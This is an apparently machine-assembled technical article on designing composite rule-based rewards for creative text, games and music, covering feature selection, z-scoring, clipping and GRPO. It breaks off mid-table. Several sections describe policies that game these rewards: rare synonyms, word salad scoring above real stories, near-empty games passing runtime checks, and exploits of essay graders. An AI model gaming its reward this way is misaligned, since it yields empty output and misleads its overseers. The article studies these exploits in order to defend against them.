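# Composite rule-based rewards for generative tasks: how to build them from features and penalty gates, and how they are gamed

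## What a composite rule-based reward is

A composite rule-based reward is a hand-written formula that assigns a single number to a generated story, image, melody or molecule. A training algorithm then adjusts the generative model, called the policy, so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. The reward is composite because it combines several measured properties, called features, which for a story might include its length and the variety of its vocabulary. It is rule-based because fixed code measures these features, sometimes with a standard tool such as a grammar parser. In the pure case, no person or AI model judges the output as a whole.

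In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the correct one. *Writing-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models for creative writing, gives the usual rule as 1 if the two answers are equivalent and −1 if they are not. Creative work has no correct answer to compare against.

### Scoring work that has no answer key

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Unlike the name of a president, the answer can't be looked up. *LitBench* (2025), a test of automatic judges of creative writing, points out that one prompt allows many different, equally valid stories. People also disagree about what counts as creative, so Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained their models on a word-association game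 with a clear winner instead of scoring prose.

A designer who wants to keep training a model on stories can still rank them. Human ratings come closest to measuring what the designer wants, but people cannot rate stories as fast as training produces them. Deshpande and colleagues used 1,024 outputs per update for 230 updates, or about 235,000 for each model.

A learned reward model replaces human raters with a neural network that scores outputs. The network learns from people's comparisons of pairs of outputs, so that the gap between two scores predicts which output a person would prefer. The network for *RLMR* (2025), a training method for creative writing, learned from 200,000 labelled samples, each a prompt with two responses. Lambert estimates that getting the most out of such data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. These models also tend to reward superficial features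 such as length and formatting, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason to look for an alternative.

The designer can instead prompt an existing language model to act as judge, which needs no new preference data. Studies disagree about how good such judges are. In *LitBench*, the best judge without special training, Claude Sonnet 3.7, rated creative writing less accurately than small trained reward models did. By contrast, *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) found that, when used for training, a judge that returned only 0 or 1 generally produced better writing models than a reward model with continuous scores. The first paper measured rating accuracy and the second measured the resulting writing, and both used models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are weak evidence about the judges available now.

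The remaining option is a formula, which takes little compute. In *CreativeGame* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the code that checks browser games takes under 10 milliseconds per game. A formula also gives the same output the same score every time, whereas Ma and colleagues say that language-model judges drift to 7 out of 10 whatever the input, and that a rise from 7 to 8 is hard to tell from noise. Anyone can inspect the formula, so when the reward rises during training, the designer can see which term rose.

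A composite rule-based reward measures only its chosen features. A formula for vocabulary and sentence structure gives no credit for a good ending. *CLIN* (2026), a scoring framework for short Persian literary texts, adds a separate quality measure because degenerate strings of words may score well on its creativity measures. A formula also applies the same criteria to every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with a fixed, generic list of criteria produced worse models than training with criteria written for each prompt. They also found that explicit weights were easy to read but hard to tune, and could be brittle. Their tasks were medical and scientific questions, and a language model checked the criteria, so the findings apply only indirectly to hand-coded story rewards.

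Many systems mix the approaches. *POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, combines a judge's score with coded penalties for repetition, wrong length and blank output.

### The general form

Most composite rewards are variations on one expression:

R = f(Σ wᵢzᵢ) × Π gⱼ

The reward is R = f(Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ) · Πⱼ gⱼ. Here zᵢ is the value of feature i on a common scale, usually its distance from the average of a fixed reference set of outputs, in standard deviations. The weight wᵢ sets how much that feature counts. The sum of the weighted values is the feature score, which the function f maps to a number that is never negative. Each gⱼ is a penalty gate for structural rule j, a requirement on form such as a length limit. The gate equals 1 when the output keeps the rule and something between 0 and 1 when the output breaks it. The mapped score is multiplied by all the gates, so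 an output that keeps every rule gets its full score, and breaking even one rule reduces it.

The reward in *CreativeGame*, a system that writes and revises browser games, shows the pattern with real weights. It adds

- 0.25 × the amount of structural change in the game's mechanics;
- 0.20 × how far the game realises the mechanics planned for it;
- 0.20 × novelty against an archive of 774 known mechanics;
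- 0.15 × a language model's creativity score;
- 0.10 × how cleanly the game runs;

and subtracts up to 0.15 for purely cosmetic changes and up to 0.10 for missing basics such as input handling. The gates come afterwards. A playability score below 0.6 multiplies the total by 0.25, and a failed runtime test multiplies it by 0.5.

The function f prevents a gate from raising a negative score. The published formula has no f, so failing a check can increase the reward for the worst games. A game that earns nothing and incurs both penalties in full totals −0.25. If it also fails the playability check, the gate multiplies that total by 0.25, which raises the reward to about −0.06. If features were measured in standard deviations, the problem would extend well beyond the worst outputs, because an average output has a feature score of zero and roughly half of an ordinary reference set scores below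 that.

Multiplying also prevents a strong feature from making up for a broken rule. *QUIET* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill gaps in stories, scores each filling as constraint satisfaction × (1 + surprise). Surprise can double the score, but a filling that ignores the constraint still gets zero. Other designs overwrite the score instead of multiplying. *SAGA* (2026), which trains models for Nordic languages, gives −1 to any text with no valid sentence. For Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, all other texts get 0.5 plus half of a weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 for the share of sentences that parse, 0.3 for their grammatical depth and 0.2 for varied vocabulary. Even a dull text that parses therefore scores far higher than one that does not.

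### How the number trains a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and therefore to every possible story. Training with a reward makes stories that score well more likely and the rest less likely. The usual algorithm in work on creative text is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning.

GRPO gives the policy one prompt and samples a group of outputs, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues and 32 in those of Deshpande and colleagues. The reward function scores each output. The algorithm then computes an advantage for output i from its reward rᵢ:

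Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Moving the probabilities past a set limit in one update doesn't improve the training objective any further, which keeps training stable.

If four stories receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the policy more likely to produce the last story and less likely to produce the first, while the middle two have no effect. Adding 10 to every reward would change nothing, because the advantages depend only on differences within the group.

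*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains that if all the outputs in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, no matter how many outputs were wrong. A rule so strict that every early attempt gets zero therefore gives the policy no direction. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences, so rewards of 0.39, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 produce the same four advantages as before. As a result, a trivial difference in word choice can affect the policy as much as a real difference in quality. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

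Most recipes add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an output and the starting model's. It is large when the policy often produces outputs that the starting model would almost never produce. Older recipes subtract this KL penalty from the reward, while *DeepSeekMath* includes it in the training objective with a weight β instead.

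The penalty is based on the idea that a reward is most reliable for the kind of output on which somebody checked it. It also limits how much the policy can learn, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) notes that several recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Those rules mostly check an answer, which a story doesn't have, so the precedent is weaker for composite story rewards. The one direct comparison on stories is in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025), which trained on a weighted sum of style, content and completeness. A very weak penalty (β = 0.0005) did slightly better than none.

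A designer can also use the reward without training the model. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n outputs for a prompt, the formula scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Best-of-n can only pick from what the model already writes, and Lambert notes that it moves much less far from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, than reinforcement learning does. It takes little compute, so a designer can use it to see which outputs a formula scores highest before training on that formula.

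### Proxies and reward hacking

Any scoring method is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the designer wants. Ackermann and colleagues class learned reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model judges as proxies, and contrast them with a true reward that nobody can compute. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it.

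Suppose a story reward includes vocabulary diversity. A policy can raise that feature by writing a story in which more happens, or by replacing plain words with rare synonyms. If both versions score the same on every feature, they get the same reward. Training then favours whichever change the policy finds first, and swapping synonyms is easier. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports a case in which stories written under a reward for varied names contained more than twice as many distinct named entities as the baseline's.

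A reward that runs real code can still be gamed. The browser check in Ma and colleagues' runtime test requires only that the canvas paints and that no errors appear. A nearly empty game could pass it, even though they write that optimisation cannot exploit the test because it executes the game.

### An invented example: the 100-word story

Suppose a designer wants a small language model to write stories of about 100 words. The reference set is 400 stories by human writers, each with an average reader rating. All the figures are invented. Code measures three features.

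| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary diversity | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Semantic distance between successive sentences | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Concreteness | 3.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Vocabulary diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. To measure semantic distance, an embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the code averages the distance from each sentence to the next. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) uses similar measures, scoring the diversity of stories with ratios of unique to total word sequences and their surprise with the average distance between consecutive sentences. Concreteness is the average score of a story's words on a scale from 1, for abstract words such as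 "justice", to 5, for concrete words such as "spoon".

A correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. All three features correlate positively with ratings, but none strongly. Vocabulary diversity and semantic distance also correlate with each other at 0.60, so they partly measure the same thing. Concreteness correlates with neither.

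A story with a diversity of 0.75, a semantic distance of 0.52 and a concreteness of 3.25 has z-values of +1, −1 and +1, meaning it is one standard deviation above the mean on diversity and concreteness and one below on semantic distance.

A story must have between 80 and 120 words and begin with the opening line supplied in the prompt. Each of these two structural rules has its own gate. If the story above has 130 words and the correct opening line, the opening-line gate stays at 1, but the length gate falls below 1 and reduces the reward by the factor the designer chose for that rule.

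## Choosing features that track human ratings

The method for choosing features comes from essay grading. In *The Imminence of Grading Essays by Computer* (1966), the educational psychologist Ellis Page separated "trins", the intrinsic qualities that a reader values, from "proxes", approximations of them that a machine can count. Apt choice of words is a trin, and average word length is a prox for it. Page measured proxes in school essays that teachers had graded, then used regression to find the weighted sum that best predicted the grades. He printed a table of the correlations among five graders and asked readers to identify which one was the computer.

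The designer of a creative reward does much the same thing:

1. List candidate features, starting from a theory of what makes the work good.
2. Measure them on outputs that people have rated.
3. Correlate each feature with the ratings.
4. Keep the features whose correlations hold on fresh outputs with fresh ratings.

### Listing candidates

Code can count hundreds of things in a story, and some will correlate with any set of ratings by chance. Starting from a theory shortens the list and gives a predicted sign for each correlation before anyone looks at the data. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta et al., 2025) begins with the psychological definition of a creative idea as novel, surprising and of high quality, and adds diversity. It measures diversity as a response's average semantic distance from other responses to the same prompt, and surprise as perplexity, which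 is high when a reference language model assigns the text low probability. For novelty, it compares the average semantic distance between the words of a response with the same average for other responses to the prompt. It has no formula for quality and uses a learned reward model instead.

Turning a theory into code can change what is measured. The novelty measure takes the absolute difference between the two averages, so it counts a response as novel whether its words are unusually close in meaning or unusually far apart. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) warns that word-sequence measures can reward new wording for an old idea. *Echoes in AI* (2025) compared several such measures with people's judgements of whether stories had similar plots. The correlations were 0.07 for how well the text compresses, 0.23 for the diversity of word sequences and 0.33 for self-BLEU, which counts word sequences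 that texts share, so rewarding a vocabulary feature is unlikely to produce more varied plots. Prompting a language model to compare the plots gave a correlation of 0.85.

Length can distort many of these measures. Vocabulary diversity falls as a text grows because common words recur. If readers also prefer shorter stories, diversity will correlate with ratings even if they don't care about vocabulary. One published correction divides the number of different words by the number expected from random draws from the whole vocabulary. For 100 draws from 30,000 equally likely words, the expected number is 99.8, so for a 100-word story the correction is almost the same as dividing by the word count. Measuring every story over its first 80 words is a simpler fix.

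### Pearson, Spearman and features with a best value

Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line relates two quantities. Spearman's applies the same formula to their ranks, so it measures how consistently one rises with the other, whatever the size of the increases. Suppose five stories have ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and feature values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 50. Spearman's correlation is 1 and Pearson's is 0.74.

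Spearman's correlation suits ratings on a five-point scale, where the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, and it is less sensitive to a single outlier. But a composite reward adds the feature values themselves, so Pearson's correlation is closer to how the formula will use them. Computing both is useful because a Spearman figure well above the Pearson figure suggests that the feature needs transforming. In the example, taking logarithms raises Pearson's correlation to 0.90.

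Both measures miss a feature that is best at a middle value. If ratings rise with the feature up to some point and fall symmetrically beyond it, both correlations are zero. Semantic distance between sentences may well behave like this. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) expect good stories to fall in the middle, since a score near zero means that the sentences repeat one another and a score near one means that they are unrelated. A scatter plot will usually show this pattern. The designer can then estimate the best value from the rated outputs and use closeness to that value as the feature, which also needs checking on fresh data.

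The peak may also lie outside the data. In the invented 100-word story example, hardly any of the 400 human stories would reach a semantic distance of 0.85, about three standard deviations above the mean, so the correlation is no evidence of how readers would rate a story there.

### Correlation within a prompt

Because GRPO compares an output only with others for the same prompt, what matters for training is whether a feature separates better from worse answers to one prompt, and a correlation over a mixed collection can be badly misleading about that. Here are six invented stories, three for each of two prompts:

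| Prompt | Concreteness | Reader rating |
|---|---|---|
| A burglary | 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 | 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 |
| A quarrel about justice | 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 | 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 |

Concreteness correlates with ratings at 0.84 across all six stories, but within each prompt the more concrete stories were rated lower, with a correlation of −1. The overall correlation is positive because readers preferred the burglary stories, and burglaries involve more objects. GRPO compares stories written for the same prompt, so a policy trained on this feature would learn to write the kind of story readers liked least.

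The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between feature values and ratings after subtracting each prompt's mean from both. Computing it requires at least two rated outputs per prompt. A hundred stories for a hundred different prompts provide no within-prompt information, and two stories for each of fifty prompts provide about half as much as a hundred stories for a single prompt.

A feature that tracks ratings across a mixed set of sentences may not track them among puns alone. *Pun Generation with Surprise* (2019) collected funniness ratings for 130 sentences: 33 puns, 33 versions with the pun word swapped out, and 64 sentences that were not puns. The paper's surprise score correlated strongly with funniness across all 130 sentences. Among the puns alone, only distinctiveness, which measures whether different words in the sentence support the pun's two meanings, correlated strongly.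 Telling puns from ordinary sentences is easier than telling good puns from bad ones. The evidence on the second task is thin because, with 33 sentences, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tested how well measurable features predicted the "taste" score in a reward for conversational humour. A language model produced this score by predicting how likely an audience was to laugh, so the results don't directly measure human amusement. Over 12,800 conversations in 1,600 training groups, 19 features together explained about 10% of the variation in taste within groups, while features of the trained model's own replies explained 1.2%. The strongest single predictor was laughter by the conversation partner, whose lines the trained model does not write. A designer should therefore check how much of a correlation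 comes from features the trained model controls. Larson also tested a surprise measure as a possible gate and rejected it, partly because it failed checks on within-group signal and agreement with raters.

### How disagreement between raters lowers a correlation

If two readers give the same story different ratings, no feature can predict both. The correlation that a designer observes is roughly

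observed r = true r × √(reliability of the ratings)

The true r is a feature's correlation with the average rating of an unlimited panel. Reliability is the share of the variation in average ratings that a new panel of the same size would reproduce. If one rater has a reliability of ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For creative work ρ can be low. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, had five people with writing or editing experience rate 600 pieces of feedback on stories. Their agreement was 0.31 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Taking ρ as 0.30, a feature with a true correlation of 0.50 would look like this:

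| Raters per output | Reliability of their average | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

A weak correlation may therefore reflect a poor feature or a small panel, and the designer can't tell which without measuring agreement between raters. But more raters per output are not always the best use of money. With the figures above, 400 ratings detect the correlation most reliably when they cover 400 outputs once each. Rating 80 outputs five times each gives a higher but much less certain correlation. A sensible compromise is to rate most outputs once and a subset several times to estimate agreement.

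Raters sometimes disagree only because they use the scale differently. *Pun Generation with Surprise* converted each worker's ratings to standard deviations from that worker's own mean before averaging, which removes the effect of harsh and lenient raters. Ismayilzada and colleagues collected more than 200,000 responses to creativity tests, each rated by at least two people and some by as many as 75, and used a statistical procedure to drop raters whose scores carried little information. Dropping these raters makes the averages more reliable, but it may also remove people with unusual taste.

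### Sampling error and fresh data

A correlation from a small sample can be far from the correlation in the population. A 95% interval can be found by converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), adding and subtracting 1.96 / √(n − 3), and converting both ends back to r. For r = 0.30 on 100 outputs, z is 0.310 and the margin is 0.199, so z lies between about 0.11 and 0.51, and r between 0.11 and 0.47. This interval is too wide to tell whether the feature is nearly useless or better than most published ones.

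The 400 stories in the invented example give narrower intervals, at 0.21 to 0.39 for vocabulary diversity, 0.31 to 0.48 for semantic distance and 0.10 to 0.29 for concreteness. These intervals assume the stories are independent. If many of them share a prompt or an author, the real uncertainty is larger.

Testing many candidate features adds another source of error. A feature unrelated to the ratings has a 5% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.20 on 100 outputs, so a designer who tries 20 such features should expect one to exceed that threshold by chance. Features that do track the ratings also tend to correlate more strongly with them in the sample used for selection than in new data, because selection favours features whose correlations were raised by chance.

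Fresh data corrects for both if the designer chose the features before seeing it. New prompts and new raters make the test harder and more informative. The fresh sample also has to be large enough. If the true correlation of concreteness is 0.20, a fresh set of 100 stories has only about an even chance of distinguishing it from zero, so one such failure is weak grounds for dropping the feature. How much a surviving feature adds also depends on its overlap with the others, and the weights have to account for this.

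### Published correlations for creative tasks

Tutone and colleagues tested the kind of feature a composite reward would use and found little correlation with human ratings. Stahl and colleagues report much higher correlations for rewards that use learned models or language-model graders, as does *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025).

| Work | What produces the score | Correlation with human ratings | Rated sample |
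|---|---|---|---|
| Tutone and colleagues | Seven metrics such as perplexity and lexical diversity | Mostly between −0.2 and 0.2 (Spearman) | 200 stories, 441 evaluations by 115 people |
| Stahl and colleagues | Three trained networks scoring feedback on stories | 0.35, 0.53 and 0.42 (Pearson) | 600 texts, five raters each |
| Singh and colleagues | Language models with checklists for novelty, fluency, flexibility and elaboration | 0.78 (Pearson) | Story generations; no sample size given |

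Tutone and colleagues compared seven metrics with people's ratings of stories on eleven qualities, from surprise to overall creativity. The Creativity Index, which measures how little of a text also appears on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity. The highest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive sentence structure and how elaborate the story seemed. Of the 77 correlations, about four would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

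Noise in the ratings explains little of the weak correlation. Each story had about 2.2 evaluations, and even if agreement between raters was as low as 0.30, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.07 to 0.10. Translation may matter more. Participants could read the stories in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers, so many probably judged different words from the ones the metrics measured. Each story was also written for a different prompt, so the within-prompt correlations are unknown.

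The correlation of 0.78 may be imprecise or too high. Singh and colleagues had people annotate 50 samples and refined the graders' checklists until they matched the human judgements. If the correlation came from a sample of that size, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.64 to 0.87. If it came from the same 50 samples, it would be too high because the checklists had been adjusted to fit them.

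Other work reports how often a reward picks the story that people prefer from a pair. If two quantities are normally distributed and have a correlation of r, they agree on a share ½ + arcsin(r)/π of random pairs, so a feature with r = 0.30 picks the better-rated output about 60% of the time. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports 68% agreement for a trained reward model on 500 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters, which by this formula corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54. The best trained models in *LitBench* agreed with Reddit votes on 78% of 2,480 pairs, but that test set left out pairs with similar vote counts, which are the hardest to judge. In the same paper, a simple linear model reached 61.2% using interpretable features that a neural network extracted from the stories.

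The correlations of 0.20 to 0.40 in the invented example are high by comparison. A designer who measures hand-coded features on real stories may well find that most of them don't track human ratings.

### Rating the outputs that training will produce

The texts people rate are often unlike the texts the reward will later score. In *LitBench*, the 78% came from stories written by people. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o then wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowd-workers compared the stories that a trained reward model ranked best and worst, and they chose the higher-ranked one 56.4% of the time. Part of the drop arises because individual choices are noisier than accumulated votes, but the best and worst of 64 stories should have been easy to tell apart.

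Stahl and colleagues saw a similar fall in correlation. Their three networks correlated with human ratings at 0.54, 0.87 and 0.65 on the data set that supplied their training labels, but fell to the figures in the table on 600 new texts. Half of those texts came from policies trained on these rewards, and the raters were also new. Three of the four systems averaged more than 4.8 out of 5 for specificity, which left little variation for the specificity network to predict. Any of these factors could have lowered the correlations, and a designer would face all of them in practice.

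Hand-coded features also correlate with ratings differently for human and AI stories. When Tutone and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, semantic diversity was the only metric with correlations larger than 0.2 in magnitude for the AI stories, and those correlations were negative. For the human stories, semantic diversity showed little or no correlation, while perplexity and lexical diversity correlated negatively with most qualities. A designer who chose features using only human stories would therefore choose the wrong ones for scoring a model's stories.

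People who are trying to write well also seldom make the mistakes that a model learns when it is trained to maximise a reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists failures that its method penalised during creative-writing training, including stories that ran past 2,000 words through repeated epilogues, and dialogue that sounded profound but contradicted itself from line to line. A designer can find such faults before training by comparing the model's stories with human ones. The *POLARIS* team derived three of the negative criteria in its judge's rubric this way.

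Automated essay scoring had this problem decades ago. For *Stumping e-rater*, a study published in 2001, the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, invited writing experts to fool its scoring program. One succeeded by repeating the same few paragraphs many times. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked with students to build the BABEL generator, which turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. The *Chronicle of Higher Education* reported that one BABEL essay scored 5.4 out of 6 on a commercial grading system.

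Paul Deane, an ETS researcher, told the *New York Times* in 2012 that e-rater was not designed to check facts. On the GRE, a human reader also scores the essay. In 2018, Cahill and Flor of ETS and Chodorow of Hunter College published *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, which describes a filter that flags computer-generated nonsense. These are reasonable defences for an exam, where few candidates submit such text and a person reads every essay. In reinforcement learning, nobody reads most of the outputs, and the policy gets thousands of attempts to find whatever scores well. This can break a feature's correlation with human ratings, even if it held among sincere writers.

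The rated collection should therefore include outputs from the policy and some deliberately bad ones. For the 100-word stories, this might be 200 stories from the untrained model and 50 made by repeating a sentence, stringing together rare nouns or shuffling the words of a good story. Shuffled stories are worth including because shuffled replies passed Larson's rejected surprise measure as often as witty ones did.

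The designer should leave the deliberately bad stories out of the main correlation. If they were included, almost any feature that separates nonsense from prose would correlate strongly with ratings, just as surprise did over the mixture of puns and ordinary sentences. The designer can check separately that each kind of bad story scores below the ordinary outputs.

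## Putting the features on one scale

A weighted sum treats one unit of each feature as equal to one unit of any other, but the units are arbitrary. In the invented 100-word story example, one unit covers the whole range of vocabulary diversity but only a quarter of the concreteness scale. Suppose the designer multiplies each raw feature by its correlation with reader ratings, which is 0.30 for vocabulary diversity, 0.40 for semantic distance and 0.20 for concreteness. The score then rises by 0.015 (0.30 × 0.05) for a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity, 0.032 for semantic distance and 0.05 for concreteness, so the feature with the smallest weight has the largest effect. If the concreteness scale ran from 100 to 500 instead of from 1 to 5, concreteness would determine almost every ranking, even with the same stories and reader opinions.

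The usual solution is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the feature's value for one output, and μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over a collection of outputs. The result does not depend on the feature's original unit.

Switching from raw units to z-scores can reverse a ranking. For example, one story might be two standard deviations above the mean on vocabulary diversity and another one standard deviation above the mean on concreteness, with both average on everything else. In raw units, the first scores 0.03 more than an average story and the second 0.05 more, so the second ranks higher. With z-scores, the first scores 0.60 more and the second 0.20 more, so the first ranks higher.

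If μ and σ are fixed, dividing a feature by σ has the same effect as dividing its weight by σ. Standardising makes the weights easier to interpret, since each becomes the number of points for a rise of one standard deviation in its feature, but it adds no information about quality. Subtracting μ shifts every story's score by the same amount, which has no effect under GRPO unless something else acts on the scores first, such as a cap, a penalty gate or the function f that keeps the score from going negative.

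### Which outputs supply the mean and standard deviation

The designer can compute μ and σ from a fixed reference set, from all the outputs in the current training update (the batch), or from the outputs for one prompt (the group). The table applies each choice to vocabulary diversity, with invented figures for a policy whose vocabulary becomes more diverse during training. The last column gives the difference in z-score between a story at 0.78 and one at 0.79, which is a difference of one distinct word in a 100-word story.

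| Source of the statistics | Mean | Standard deviation | z-score at 0.78 | Gain from one more different word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 human stories | 0.70 | 0.05 | +1.6 | 0.20 |
| Batch, early in training | 0.72 | 0.04 | +1.5 | 0.25 |
| Batch, late in training | 0.84 | 0.03 | −2.0 | 0.33 |
| Late group for one prompt | 0.77 | 0.01 | +1.0 | 1.00 |

With a fixed reference set, a story gets the same score at any point in training, so the designer can compare rewards over time and see the policy drift. Once the policy's stories average 0.84 on diversity, their average z-score is 2.8, far above nearly all the human stories. The formula does nothing to stop this, since going from 2.8 to 3.0 adds as much reward as going from 0 to 0.2, although the reference set contains almost no evidence about how readers would rate stories this diverse.

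Batch statistics move with the policy, so the average z-score is zero in every batch, and a chart of it would stay flat even if the stories changed completely. The moving mean has little other effect, because GRPO subtracts its own mean. The moving standard deviation matters more. As the policy settles on a high diversity, its stories' diversity scores become more alike and σ falls, so each additional distinct word adds more reward. A feature therefore keeps influencing training as strongly as it did at the start, even when the policy has little room left to improve it. The batch's σ also depends on its prompts, because a mix of stories about burglaries and quarrels over justice will vary more in concreteness than stories about burglaries alone.

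Group statistics remove differences between prompts, which suits a method that only compares outputs for the same prompt, but they are noisy with few outputs. For roughly normal data, the typical error in an estimated standard deviation is about 4% with 400 outputs, 18% with 16 and 41% with 4.

Group z-scores also exaggerate small differences when the standard deviation is near zero. Suppose the four stories in a group have concreteness values of 3.00, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.01. Replacing one word in a hundred with a word rated one point higher would produce that difference. The group z-scores are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. At a weight of 0.20, the last story gains 0.46 over the others, compared with 0.008 on the reference scale. If all four values were identical, the formula would divide zero by zero.

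Implementations usually add a small constant to σ. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) does this when training a model to turn recorded notes into readable music code. A tiny constant prevents division by zero but leaves the example above almost unchanged. A floor works better. The code then divides by the group's standard deviation or a quarter of the reference standard deviation, whichever is larger. With a floor of 0.0625, the last story's advantage over the others shrinks from 0.46 to about 0.03.

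For a hand-written reward, fixed statistics are the safer starting point because they keep the meaning of the score constant. Problems remain when a feature goes far outside the reference range or varies much less within a group than it did in the reference set.

### Extreme values and clipping

The invented example shows the first problem. An ordinary, decent story has a vocabulary diversity of 0.78, a semantic distance of 0.68 and a concreteness of 2.75. For a word salad, made of unrelated words with hardly any repeats, the values are 0.95, 0.92 and 3.00. With correlations as weights, the two texts score as follows.

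| | Diversity z | Distance z | Concreteness z | Feature score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 1.6 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.48 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.68 |
| Word salad | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1.50 + 1.60 + 0.00 = 3.10 |

The salad scores more than four times as much. The formula extrapolates correlations from the human stories to five standard deviations above the mean, where there are no human stories.

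A common remedy is clipping, which replaces any z-score beyond a limit with the limit itself. With limits of −2 and +2, the salad's z-scores become 2, 2 and 0, and its score falls to 1.4, still above the ordinary story's unchanged 0.68. At ±1 the salad scores 0.7 and the ordinary story 0.5, and the salad stays ahead at every tighter limit because it always has the maximum on the two features with the largest weights. Passing the total through an increasing function, such as a logistic curve, does not change the order either.

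GRPO also cancels most of the effect of clipping. Suppose the salad is in a group with three ordinary stories that score 0.68, 0.50 and 0.40. Without clipping, the salad's advantage is +1.73 and all three stories get negative advantages. Clipping cuts the salad's reward by more than half, but its advantage is still +1.67 because GRPO then divides by a smaller standard deviation. Training on this group would still make the salad more likely and all three stories less likely.

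Clipping removes the incentive to push a feature past the limit. A policy that has reached +2 on diversity gains nothing from +5, and if every story in a group is above the limit, the feature stops affecting that group. Clipping changes few scores among ordinary texts, since only about 5% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. But word salad above the limit still gets the maximum diversity score, so to penalize it the designer needs a formula that lowers the score when diversity is too high.

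One such formula increases the reward as the z-score rises to +2, then reduces it at the same rate, so that a z-score of +4 gives 0 and +5 gives −1. The salad then scores −0.30, and the ordinary story still scores 0.68. The turning point is a judgement, because hardly any human stories are extreme enough to test it. The designer would need to rate some deliberately extreme texts to check it.

### Scoring closeness to human values

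A more thorough change is to stop rewarding high values and reward typical ones. The clearest recent example comes from Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper mostly about AI research assistants that also trains a model to write better prose. For the story task, the model reads about 2,500 words of a novel by a Nobel or Pulitzer prize-winner and writes the next 300 or so. The author's real continuation serves as the human reference. A language model scores the attempt against a rubric, and code multiplies that score by a style factor, the mean of 12 separate style scores:

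reward = rubric score × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₂) / 12

The 12 features are simple counts. They cover the number of paragraphs, the average and spread of sentence length, word length, the share of long words, two measures of vocabulary diversity, four rates of punctuation and the share of dialogue. For each feature, the code measures how far the model's value lies from the value in the author's own continuation, in standard deviations of human writing. A distance of up to 1 earns a full score of 1. Beyond that the score falls in a straight line and reaches a floor, φ, at a distance of 4:

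s = 1 − (1 − φ) × (distance − 1) / 3

The 100-word example has no human version of each story, so the reference means take its place. With a floor of 0, the ordinary story's distances of 1.6, 1.0 and 1.0 score 0.8, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.93. The salad's distances of 5, 4 and 0 score 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.33. The ordinary story now correctly ranks above the salad, because the scoring penalises too much diversity as heavily as too little.

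In a small study, Li and colleagues compared an untrained 27-billion-parameter model with one trained on the rubric alone and one trained on both the rubric and the style factor.

| Measure | Human | Untrained | Rubric only | Rubric and style factor |
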